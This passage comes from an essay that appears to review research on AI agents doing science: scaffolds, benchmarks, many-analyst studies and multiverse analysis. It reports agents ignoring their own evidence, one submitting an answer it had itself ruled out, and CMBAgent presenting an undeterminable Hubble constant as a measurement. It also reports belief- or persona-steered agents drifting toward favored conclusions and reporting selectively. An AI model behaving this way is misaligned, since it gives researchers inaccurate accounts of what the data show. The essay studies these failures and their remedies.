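P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly.

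A second statistical model then predicted success in the agent runs from these abilities, the domain and difficulty level, the individual task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1 percent, the scaffold for 1.5 percent and the length of the tool descriptions for 0.1 percent. In the abstract, Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4 percent to the language model as a whole, but in their appendix the language model's share is 45.2 percent, which includes knowledge as well as reasoning.

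Shares like these depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose to compare. Suppose three models average 20, 50 and 80 on a test, and one scaffold raises every score by 2 points while the other lowers it by 2. The scaffold then accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance. If the models average 48, 50 and 52 and the scaffolds shift scores by 15 points instead, the scaffold accounts for 99 percent. Ríos-García and colleagues put models of very different ability into two similar scaffolds, so the scaffold was likely to account for a small share. They acknowledge that their scores show only what minimal scaffolds achieve.

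Their statistical model also assumes that switching scaffolds has the same effect on every language model, but in their data the effect differs widely between models. The table shows the average of their published scores for 17 combinations of domain and difficulty, weighted equally.

| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

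GPT-OSS-120B came last by a wide margin in one scaffold and beat GPT-4o in the other. On the catalyst surface, its score went from 0 to perfect. Formatting probably explains much of the difference, because 41 percent of the model's traces contained malformed output, such as a missing closing tag. Changing the scaffold let the program read the model's tool calls, but probably didn't make the model better at science.

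### Turning traces into graphs

To see how agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues turned just over 600 traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment and commitment, then drew arrows between them, for example from a hypothesis to its test, or from an old hypothesis to the one that replaced it. A program then searched the graphs for patterns. It counted a result as ignored if no arrow led from it to anything later.

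Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 percent of traces and left a hypothesis untested in 53 percent. In 71 percent they never updated a belief. In 26 percent they revised a hypothesis because evidence refuted it, and in just 7 percent they tested one hypothesis in several independent ways.

In one run, Claude proposed a molecule whose simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote that this mismatch ruled the molecule out, but still submitted it as the final answer. The agent already had the evidence and had interpreted it correctly, so a better spectrum would not have helped.

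Failures like this are real, but the percentages are much less certain:

- A long run has more chances to ignore something. If an agent overlooks 5 percent of its results at random, it will overlook at least one in 23 percent of runs with 5 results and 79 percent of runs with 30. This may be why Claude, the most successful model, ignored evidence in 81 percent of traces and GPT-OSS-120B in only 35 percent.
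- Every tool output counted as evidence, even a list of files, and ignoring some of these does no harm. The rate was highest in the procedural domains (82 percent) and lowest where agents had to test hypotheses (60 percent).
- The instructions told the labeling model to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. It also saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could easily miss evidence that an agent used much later. Each missing arrow can make evidence look ignored.
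- Experts agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels in a sample of 25 traces. But they were reviewing the model's labels rather than drawing their own graphs, which makes a missing arrow easy to overlook.
- A table in the appendix gives the rate of revision after refutation as 41 percent for Claude and 21 percent for GPT-4o. The text of the same appendix gives 4 and 1 percent.

The graphs also can't show whether the scaffold affects reasoning, because all of them came from ReAct runs. Experts hand-labeled a separate set of 773 traces that included both ReAct and tool calling. Claude stated a plan 240 times with ReAct and 34 times with tool calling, while the experts marked its reasoning as wrong 319 times with ReAct and 332 times with tool calling. These are raw counts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a scaffold can make a planner write down much more of its plan without making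 its reasoning much better.

### Starting from another run's steps

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave new agents steps from an earlier successful run on the same task, replayed the tool calls and let the agents continue from there. Some agents received the first one or two steps, and others received all but the last one or two.

When agents had to train a property-prediction program, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to beat the usual success rate, but when they had to identify ions or a molecule's structure, success improved only if they received almost the whole run. Failed runs also did more damage on the identification tasks, where agents that inherited nearly all of one succeeded at most 12 percent of the time, compared with at least 40 percent in property prediction.

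Ríos-García and colleagues say that the bad reasoning patterns persisted even when agents received nearly complete successful runs. But the experiment measured success, which rose in those cases, rather than the patterns. Giving an agent good steps to start from is also different from improving the scaffold, which could check for contradictions after every result. Without such a check, nothing stops the agent from ignoring the next contradiction.

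They also measured how often an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. In ion identification and structure determination, the measured rate fell below 5 percent after four to six attempts. A steep fall was to be expected, because the earlier runs for the head-start experiment came from tasks that agents solved 20 to 80 percent of the time. A task that an agent solves 55 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of five successes in a row. The inconsistency still matters to a laboratory that runs an agent once and trusts the answer. A scaffold can automatically repeat the run and compare the answers, which would often expose the problem without an answer key.

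### Later tests of ignored evidence

All three models in the study now have successors. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* noted that it was not yet known how agents built on reasoning models, which train on step-by-step solutions, would do on the benchmark. The study did include one model that produces reasoning text before it answers, GPT-OSS-120B. Later studies have found similar failures but also suggest that a scaffold can reduce them.

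*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, a scaffold built to deal with unsupported claims and failures to revise. The agent investigates a simulated world with unfamiliar laws, and each of its hypotheses is a small program that predicts the results of experiments. After every experiment, the scaffold reruns all the hypotheses on all the results so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The language model then reads the labels and divides its confidence among the hypotheses. When the agent first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole record and lets it reconsider.

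Suppose an agent hypothesizes that a force falls with the square of the distance. It measures a force of 8 at distance 1, so the hypothesis predicts 0.5 at distance 4, but the agent later measures 1 there. An agent in a simple scaffold might overlook the difference, but EpiCompass would record a conflict and keep showing it until the agent found a law that fit, such as one in which the force falls with distance to the power of 1.5.

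Yu and colleagues tested the scaffold with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B on three benchmarks. It beat the best of three simpler scaffolds on the main score in every combination of model and benchmark, with the same budget of experiments. The largest relative gains in accuracy were 21.0 percent on enzyme reactions and 19.9 percent on altered physical laws. For example, a relative gain of 20 percent would raise accuracy from 50 to 60 percent. Unsupported claims and failures to revise also became less common.

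This is good evidence that scaffolds can improve how agents use evidence. But the same language model still proposes the hypotheses, sets the confidence levels and picks the final answer. The tasks also suit the method unusually well, because a program can check any hypothesis against any result. A hypothesis like "this mutation causes disease by breaking a binding site" is much harder to run as code.

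Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents biology questions with data on individual cells, then edited the data so that the evidence for the right answer was missing or pointed to a different one. The agents built on Claude models answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 percent with no data. Only 41 percent of their answers met a stricter standard, which required the agent to answer correctly with the original data, react when the evidence was removed and follow the evidence when it was reversed. One agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 wasn't in the dataset but chose it anyway because it was the only option left.

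On ten questions about genes, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58 to 93 percent. Because the model was the same, much of its tendency to ignore the data came from what it associated with the names. An ordinary program can hide the names, but this also keeps the model from using knowledge that is usually correct. A biologist who saw a familiar gene do the opposite of what they expected might reasonably suspect the dataset too, but would be expected to say so.

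### What documentation did for CMBAgent

CMBAgent is a much more elaborate scaffold than the two in the eight-domain study. Xu, Sarkar and colleagues built it from about 30 language-model agents for cosmology research (*Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents*, 2025). The agents work without human intervention. A planner proposes steps, a reviewer criticizes them, and a controller passes the approved steps to an engineer, which writes code, or a researcher, which interprets results.

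Rawat and Flek first tested its simpler mode, which skips planning, on 14 well-specified calculations with CAMB, a program that computes, among other things, the expected pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Each system attempted every calculation ten times. The score was the accuracy of the settings times the accuracy of the resulting curve, or zero if the system produced no valid output.

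| System | Attempts with valid output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

Rawat and Flek report a roughly sixfold gain, from 0.15 to 0.85 with documentation. Their abstract gives the score without documentation as about 0, but that is the language model's score on its own.

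It is also unclear which model CMBAgent used. In their conclusion, Rawat and Flek say all three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but in their methods they say CMBAgent ran in its default configuration. Xu and colleagues used larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the default included one of those, some of the gain over GPT-4o-mini alone came from a better model. The benefit of documentation is more certain, because Xu and colleagues also found a large benefit when they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without it. All these models are well behind current ones, which may follow more of CAMB's conventions without documentation.

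Without the documentation, about 47 percent of attempts ran and used roughly the right settings but produced a wrong curve. Even with it, CMBAgent nearly always failed two of the calculations. In one, most attempts left out an option that controls the units, which made the result wrong by a factor of about 100,000. A scaffold can only give the planner what an expert has written down, and the documentation didn't explain which convention to use there.

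### A Hubble constant the supernovae could not supply

Rawat and Flek then gave CMBAgent's planning mode four research problems. One used observations of Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all have nearly the same true brightness. The agents had to estimate the Hubble constant H₀, which is how fast the universe is expanding today, and Ω_Λ, the share of its energy that is dark energy.

A supernova looks faint if it is far away or if it gives off little light. Astronomers write this as

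m = M + 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs)

where m is how bright the supernova looks, M is its absolute (true) brightness and d is its distance. Larger values of m and M mean fainter. In the standard cosmological model, a supernova's distance is 1/H₀ times a quantity D, which depends on Ω_Λ and on the supernova's redshift z, the stretching of its light by the expansion. Substituting this gives

m = (M − 5 log₁₀ H₀) + 5 log₁₀ D(z, Ω_Λ) + constant

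Ω_Λ changes how brightness varies with redshift, so the observations can determine it. But M and H₀ appear only together, in the first bracket. Raising H₀ from 70 to 73 puts every supernova closer and makes it look about 9 percent brighter. If every supernova were also about 8 percent less luminous, they would all look the same as before. Without a separate measurement of distance or true brightness, supernovae can't determine H₀.

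All four completed runs recovered the accepted value of Ω_Λ almost exactly, and Rawat and Flek scored the task at 0.97 based only on that value. But the agents also reported H₀ as a measurement, although the data couldn't determine it. The published example gives H₀ as 69.99 ± 0.34 kilometers per second per megaparsec and doesn't mention this limitation.

Rawat and Flek say that the agents added H₀ against their instructions, but the prompt in the appendix asks for H₀ as well. The agents did what the user wanted, but they should have objected to the question.

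Rawat and Flek's explanation also seems incomplete. They say the value merely reflects the range the agents had allowed, 50 to 90, but that range alone would give an uncertainty of about 11.5, not 0.34. A likelier source is the data file, which lists each supernova's distance modulus, m − M, rather than its apparent brightness. Whoever calculated those values needed a figure for M, and the fit probably returned the H₀ that goes with it. If so, a user who widened the allowed range as a check would have got the same answer and trusted it more. Letting M vary in the fit would have exposed the problem, because the uncertainty in H₀ would have become enormous.

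Xu and colleagues had given CMBAgent almost the same request a year earlier and reported that it solved the task on the first attempt. Their published plan has the researcher agent discuss any "tension" between the resulting H₀ and other measurements, which wrongly treats the result as an independent measurement. Because the scaffold produced a written plan, a cosmologist could have noticed this error before any code ran, but the scaffold's own reviewer had let it through.

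The agents did worse on the other problems. When they estimated the mass of a galaxy's dark matter halo, their answers differed by a factor of nearly 800, and in one run the estimate of another quantity fell at the edge of the range the agent had allowed for it. No run produced a warning that its estimates were unphysical. Rawat and Flek made only five attempts per problem and didn't try these problems without the planning steps, so they can't say whether planning helped or hurt.

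### What a scaffold can carry

The evidence is best for tool selection, where documentation and a format the program can read each made agents much more successful without a new model. Planning and review also helped with ordinary programming. Xu and colleagues' system solved 39 of 50 data-analysis problems with them and 33 without. The gain is modest and the test small, but the result fits the larger effects of documentation.

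Scaffolds can also take over the routine parts of interpretation. Ordinary code can keep every result in view, flag a conflict with a prediction, repeat a run, or warn that an estimate has reached the edge of its allowed range. A range warning would have caught one of the halo runs, and comparing the runs would have shown that they gave different masses. Scaffolds have not been shown to decide how much a conflict matters when no formula connects the hypothesis to the result. EpiCompass leaves even the simpler decisions about confidence to the model.

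There is almost no evidence that a scaffold improves problem framing. The benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used supply the question and the measure of success, so they don't test framing, and CMBAgent's reviewer accepted an ill-posed question. Stronger models haven't clearly solved the problem either. *EurekaBench* (2026) reports that seven leading agents often predicted results accurately but rarely found mechanisms that gave people insight, because they tended to treat discovery as improving a score.

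People can still build framing into a scaffold one case at a time, as Eulig did by giving agents the right formula for the particle detector. For the supernova problem, a few lines of code could let M vary whenever an agent tries to measure H₀. A cosmologist who knows about the problem would have to write them, and others could then read and criticize the cosmologist's judgment. If nobody has anticipated a problem, the scaffold has no code for it, and the planner has to detect it.

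## Is there one right judgment to check against?

Checking a planner's judgment requires a standard to compare it with. Sometimes the standard is clear, as when CMBAgent reported a Hubble constant that its data couldn't determine. But competent scientists disagree about many choices in an analysis, such as which measure to use, whom to exclude and what to adjust for, and these choices can change the answer.

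### Many teams, one dataset

Several projects have measured this disagreement by giving many teams of scientists the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that players with dark skin have double the odds of a red card. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant difference. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work explained little of the spread, so choosing better analysts probably wouldn't have settled the question.

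Disagreement was even wider in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 conclusions, supported it in 23, and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12. Breznau and colleagues examined 107 features of the analyses and the teams, but 95.2 percent of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. Teams also seemed to interpret similar numbers differently.

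In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. The survey asked about six policy areas, including jobs, healthcare and pensions, and there was more than one measure of immigration. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points seem right. A user's request to an agent is often just as vague, and the planner then has to frame the problem by choosing a precise version of the request. But if vagueness causes the disagreement, a more precise question should reduce the disagreement.

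Yes-or-no answers can also exaggerate disagreement. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on the same brain scans, and no two teams used the same workflow. The teams disagreed a lot about which hypotheses held, but *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present images, points out that many of their brain maps were strongly correlated before the teams applied a significance cutoff. Two teams with nearly the same map can give opposite answers if one result falls just above the cutoff and the other just below.

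### AI analysts disagree too

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the soccer study with AI agents and added two datasets, one on programmers' use of AI and one on television news and political views. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, which removes much of the vagueness that Engzell criticized. They used four models and five personas, which are prompts that give the agent an attitude toward the hypothesis. They told agents with the most skeptical persona that the hypothesis was implausible, and encouraged agents with the most eager persona to search for an analysis that supported it.

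An AI auditor read the full transcripts and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis still differed between the two extreme personas by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. The auditor rejected 57 percent of the runs with the most eager persona and 21 percent of those with the most skeptical one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

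In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a larger effect from beliefs alone. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions: immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and never asked for a particular result. Each of the 160 agents fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

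Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raised support for welfare, while agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it lowered support. The gap was 72 percent as large as the gap between human teams with those views. The human gap comes from a later reanalysis of Breznau and colleagues' study. The original analysis had found no significant link between researchers' beliefs and their results, so analysts can disagree even about whether beliefs matter. A smaller gap between the agents remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship from the data.

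The gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents kept searching. In one case, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent found nearly the same negative association. The first took it as evidence, while the second suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and added controls. Either response is defensible on its own, but an agent that looks for problems only in unwelcome results will drift toward the answer it started with. The agents then widened the gap by reporting results that fit their beliefs better than their average result did. The longer search may be why beliefs mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' study.

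Agents with the same attitudes can also disagree. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. For the hypothesis about trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1 percent a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6 percent a year.

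Two analyses of whether a fund's trading volume rose can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. If the fund trades 100 million shares at $200 on one day and 70 million at $400 some years later, share volume has fallen by 30 percent, but dollar volume has risen from $20 billion to $28 billion. A checker would find no mistake in either analysis, because the question didn't say which kind of volume mattered.

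Gao and Xiao then tested whether the agents would settle on a best method:

- After written reviews from other AI agents, 42 percent of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same.
- After seeing the five top-rated reports, agents that converged on the same kind of measure agreed much more closely, with 80 to 99 percent less spread.

In the second result, the agents seem to have been copying rather than making progress. When measuring trading volume, 87 percent of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A good argument for one measure should have moved most agents in the same direction. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

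### Why checking one run at a time is not enough

Most of the conflicting analyses in Miao and colleagues' study passed review. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training passed 31 of a sample of 40. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs. The reviewers may have missed some errors, but nothing suggests that one side did worse work.

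This makes selective reporting, in which someone publishes favorable results and leaves out the rest, hard to detect. It can happen in four steps:

1. The data and the question allow many defensible analyses, some of which support a claim and some of which don't.
2. The choice of model or persona affects which of these analyses an agent runs and reports.
3. A user runs several agents, or the same agent several times, and submits the report they like best.
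4. A reviewer examines that report and correctly finds no serious error.

In an invented study, researchers test whether a sleep drug improves memory. They can use either of two memory tests, include everyone or only the people who attended every session, and adjust for exercise or not. These three choices give eight possible analyses. Exercise may affect both sleep and memory, which is a reason to adjust for it. But people who sleep better may exercise more, and then adjusting would remove part of the drug's effect. The table shows the estimated improvement in points for each analysis. Estimates above about 2 are statistically significant.

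| Memory test and adjustment | Everyone | Full attendance only |
|---|---|---|
| Test A, not adjusted for exercise | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Test A, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Test B, not adjusted | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Test B, adjusted | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Two of the eight analyses give a significant benefit. If an agent is equally likely to choose any of them, one run has a 25 percent chance of finding a benefit. The chance that at least one of k independent runs finds it is

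P = 1 − 0.75^k

which comes to 76 percent for five runs and 94 percent for ten. Miao and colleagues' runs cost about $1.68 each, so ten would cost about $17. If a persona doubled the chance per run to 50 percent, four runs would be enough to reach 94 percent.

A process check on the published run wouldn't detect this. That run's trace can show which alternatives the agent tried and dropped, and whether it picked out favorable experiments, but it contains nothing about the nine other runs that the user deleted. To find selective reporting across runs, a reviewer has to know how many runs there were and what their results were.

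### Reporting every defensible analysis

One remedy is multiverse analysis, in which researchers run all the defensible analyses and report the spread of results. In the sleep example, they would report that seven of eight estimates were positive, that the median was 0.95 points, and that only the two analyses using test A without adjusting for exercise were significant. Readers would then know that the claim depends on the choice of test and on whether to adjust for exercise, and could argue about both.

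AI agents can do this on a much larger scale. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, and 71 percent gave a negative estimate. The measure of immigration mattered most. Analyses based on the share of immigrants already living in a country leaned strongly negative, while those based on the yearly change in that share leaned positive.

They also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the defensible analyses:

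m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

In the sleep example, 2.4 is the highest of eight results, so one-eighth of the analyses are at or above it and m is 0.25. With only eight analyses, m can't be lower. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no effect and the analysis were fixed in advance, while an m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. One human team's result on immigration was 12.2 standard errors below zero, which is overwhelming by the usual test, but its m-value was 0.03.

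Miao and colleagues found that 13.5 percent of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the agents' distribution, which they think is consistent with substantial selective reporting. That conclusion is uncertain, partly because an unusual analysis can be the best one. About a fifth of the human analyses also used a type of statistical model that the agents hadn't used, so some may look extreme only because the agents missed a reasonable method.

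A multiverse of defensible analyses helps separate a planner's errors from differences of opinion. In NIBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra judged a claim "undetermined" although the claim held under every method the experts tried, so that verdict is hard to defend. If the methods had split evenly, marking one answer as correct would have penalized some planners for a reasonable choice. Benchmark designers could therefore score a planner strictly where the defensible analyses agree, and check only whether it reported that the answer depends on the method where they disagree.

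Someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible. Gao and Xiao built a system to do this and applied it to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 each. One agent lists the possible choices, and another rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate. For one study, all 216 analyses agreed with the published direction of the effect, which is stronger support than a normal paper can offer. For another, none of the 180 analyses supported the published conclusion under the significance test that the validating agent had chosen. A model from a second company chose a different test, and 38 percent of its analyses supported the conclusion. The two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. The disagreement is now about which analyses to include, but this is still an improvement because the reasons are written down and a statistician can challenge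 them.

A multiverse can also leave out choices that nobody thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) looked for such choices in the code of 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer runs and 19 of the original human analyses. It used language models to find every point where the analyses diverged, without a list prepared in advance. It found 317 such points, although repeating the last part of the process on the same input gave anywhere from 281 to 317. Only 17 were both common and seriously contested. About 60 percent of the most common decision points had no counterpart in the list Bertran and colleagues used to classify the runs.

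The written reports were also incomplete. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64 percent of the decisions in the agents' code from the agents' reports, and about 53 percent for the human teams. So a reviewer who wants to know which choices an agent made also has to read its code.

### Committing to a plan in advance

Preregistration is an older remedy in which researchers write down their analysis plan before they see the results, so that they can't choose a method because they like its answer. In the sleep example, a team that picked one of the eight analyses without looking would have a 25 percent chance of reporting a benefit, instead of 94 percent after ten tries. But readers of the resulting paper still wouldn't know that most of the other analyses found no significant benefit.

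Preregistration also doesn't make different teams agree. Breznau and colleagues had every team submit its plan before running its models, and the results still ranged from large negative to large positive effects. This suggests that much of the variation in scientific results comes from honest differences in judgment, which a rule against changing the plan can't remove.

AI agents also create a new loophole. A user could have ten agents each register a plan, let all ten follow their plans exactly, and publish only the favorable report. To prevent this, the user would also have to register the number of runs and promise to report all of them. A user who already has the data can also try analyses in private and then register the one that worked. This used to take weeks and now takes minutes. Registration is therefore much more convincing if it happens before anyone, including an agent, has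 access to the data.

The two remedies work better together. Researchers can register a set of analyses and the rule for summarizing them, then run them all. This limits selective reporting and shows how much the answer depends on the method.

### What cheap repetition can and cannot measure

Human analysts vary too, so variation alone is a weak reason to trust agents less. Until recently, measuring how much human analysts vary was rarely practical. The study of finance researchers that Gao and Xiao imitated involved 343 people and about 27 years of work, while their own version took 25 hours and cost $1,558. Agents also make controlled experiments possible. Bertran and colleagues could change one sentence of a prompt and keep everything else the same, whereas Silberzahn and colleagues could only compare analysts who differed in many ways at once. A developer can therefore measure how much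 a planner's conclusions depend on irrelevant details of a request, even without knowing the right answer.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyze government appointments in a Canadian province, in 480 attempts overall. Repeated attempts with the same model, prompt and settings often gave different estimates, mostly because of small choices in preparing the data. Most attempts still found no significant relationship, so the conclusion was fairly stable in this case. Cui and Alexander recommend running any such analysis several times, with models from at least two providers.

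This reply is limited because repeated runs measure only the choices that agents make. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change by fitting a trend line with ordinary least squares, a standard statistical method. None used relative changes from one period to the next, although 58 percent of the human teams in the earlier study had. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the trend line. Still, if no agent in 150 independent runs uses a method, the chance of any one run using it is probably below 2 percent. Running another thousand of the same agents would measure their habits more precisely but probably add little about the method they overlook.

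A shared habit can also make a result look more certain than it is. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents on OpenAI models, 34 of them measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points a year for the OpenAI agents and 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who used only the OpenAI models might have concluded that the trend in volume was well established, when the agents had mostly made the same choice about how to measure volume.

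Using several models helps with habits that differ between them. Even models from the same company can differ. 87 percent of the agents on Claude Sonnet used one kind of measure for market efficiency, and every agent on Claude Opus used another. But Bisht and colleagues found that models from different companies converge on similar ideas, which suggests they may also share blind spots. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set of analyses with an OpenAI model, the ranking of the human results was almost the same as in the Claude version. That is reassuring if the two models tend to make different mistakes, but two models with the same blind spot would agree just as closely.

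## Does experiment catch bad judgment?

An experiment can sometimes reveal a method that none of the agents would think of, however many are run, because its result doesn't depend on the planner's habits. This is why King expects an agent that keeps testing its ideas to find its own mistakes. That expectation is most realistic when a test takes seconds and gives a definite answer.

### Why cheap checks make up for weak judgment

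The results of program search, like those of formal mathematics, are easy to check, because a computer can run and score each proposed algorithm. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, an agent that generates many candidate algorithms, keeps the highest scorers and builds the next generation from them. Nearly all the candidates can be bad, because each takes few resources and the low scorers are discarded. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most of the recent discoveries by AI systems have come from areas where checking is fairly fast, and agents now solve several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems a month.

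Tests in biomedicine are slower and less conclusive, as Zitnik and co-authors acknowledge. To see how this affects the planner's role, suppose a planner proposes 1,000 ideas, and a laboratory test passes 80 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones.

| | Weak planner (1 idea in 100 is true) | Better planner (1 in 10 is true) |
|---|---|---|
| True ideas that pass | 8 | 80 |
| False ideas that pass | about 50 | 45 |
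| Share of passing ideas that are true | 14% | 64% |

A proof checker that never passed a false idea would raise the bottom row to 100 percent for both planners, and the weak one would only waste more computing time. With the laboratory test, most of the weak planner's apparent successes are false. A second test with independent errors would raise the share that are true from 14 to 72 percent, and a third would raise it to 98 percent. But each round may take months, and repeating the same test often repeats the same error. A laboratory that can test only 20 ideas should expect two true ideas from the better planner and usually none from the weak planner. So the results depend most on the planner's judgment in the fields where experiments are worst at correcting it.

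An agent that only analyzes existing data doesn't even have a slow test. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) compares it with a coding agent. A failed test rules out a program, so each round of testing leaves fewer candidates. A data-analysis agent can keep changing the sample, the adjustments and the statistical model, but without new measurements it mostly adds more plausible explanations.

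Fa and Culjak had two agents analyze the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no link. Each reached its assigned conclusion using defensible methods. For every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per liter of blood serum, the first agent found depression scores 0.045 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 0.068 to 0.023 lower. The second agent reported its result per nanomole, but converted to the same scale, its estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher.

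The second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the two estimates conflict much less than the headlines do. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a tiny effect on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. But Fa and Culjak's main point doesn't depend on the conflict. Neither agent could have shown that taking vitamin D improves mood, however many analyses it ran, but a randomized trial could.

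Fa and Culjak expect this problem to be temporary, because agents with automated laboratories will be able to design and run the decisive experiments themselves. Google DeepMind is more cautious because automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and cells still need time to grow.

### What a successful experiment leaves open

Experiments check outcomes best when a laboratory can measure the claim directly. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to chosen targets and that two outside laboratories tested them. A laboratory can find out whether a design binds without knowing how Claude arrived at it.

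An experiment can also compare planners. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two drugs, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the agent's judgment was better. If the five drugs, two of them effective, had been split between the lists at random, both effective drugs would have landed on the agent's list 30 percent of the time. Developers are also more likely to publicize a success than a failure.

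A much larger experiment of this kind would still test only whether these drugs reduce scarring in these cells. It couldn't show whether a drug on neither list would have worked better, because nobody tested that drug. It also couldn't show whether scarring in a dish was the right thing to study for helping patients.

Mathematics has the same limit, since a proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is dull or important. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and decide which questions to pursue.

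Experiments can test a stated mechanism, but only if a rival mechanism predicts something different. For two explanations, A and B:

odds of A against B after the result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

If A makes the result four times as likely as B does, the odds of A over B go up fourfold. If both make it equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however carefully the laboratory works. For example, a drug that reduces scarring by an unexpected route passes the same test as one that works for the reason the agent gave. Similarly, the agents in Eulig's particle study could defend a sound result with the wrong physics. Part of the planner's job is to find an experiment with a ratio far from 1, which requires thinking of explanation B.

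### The A-Lab and its new compounds

A ratio close to 1 caused a long dispute about the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

The A-Lab is a good test of King's view because it went from proposal to experiment to next proposal with little human help, though it wasn't strictly a hybrid science agent because no general language model planned the work. People chose the targets from a database of computed materials. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An X-ray machine measured each product, and machine-learning models identified the compounds in it. If the target made up less than half of the product, the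 system could try another recipe.

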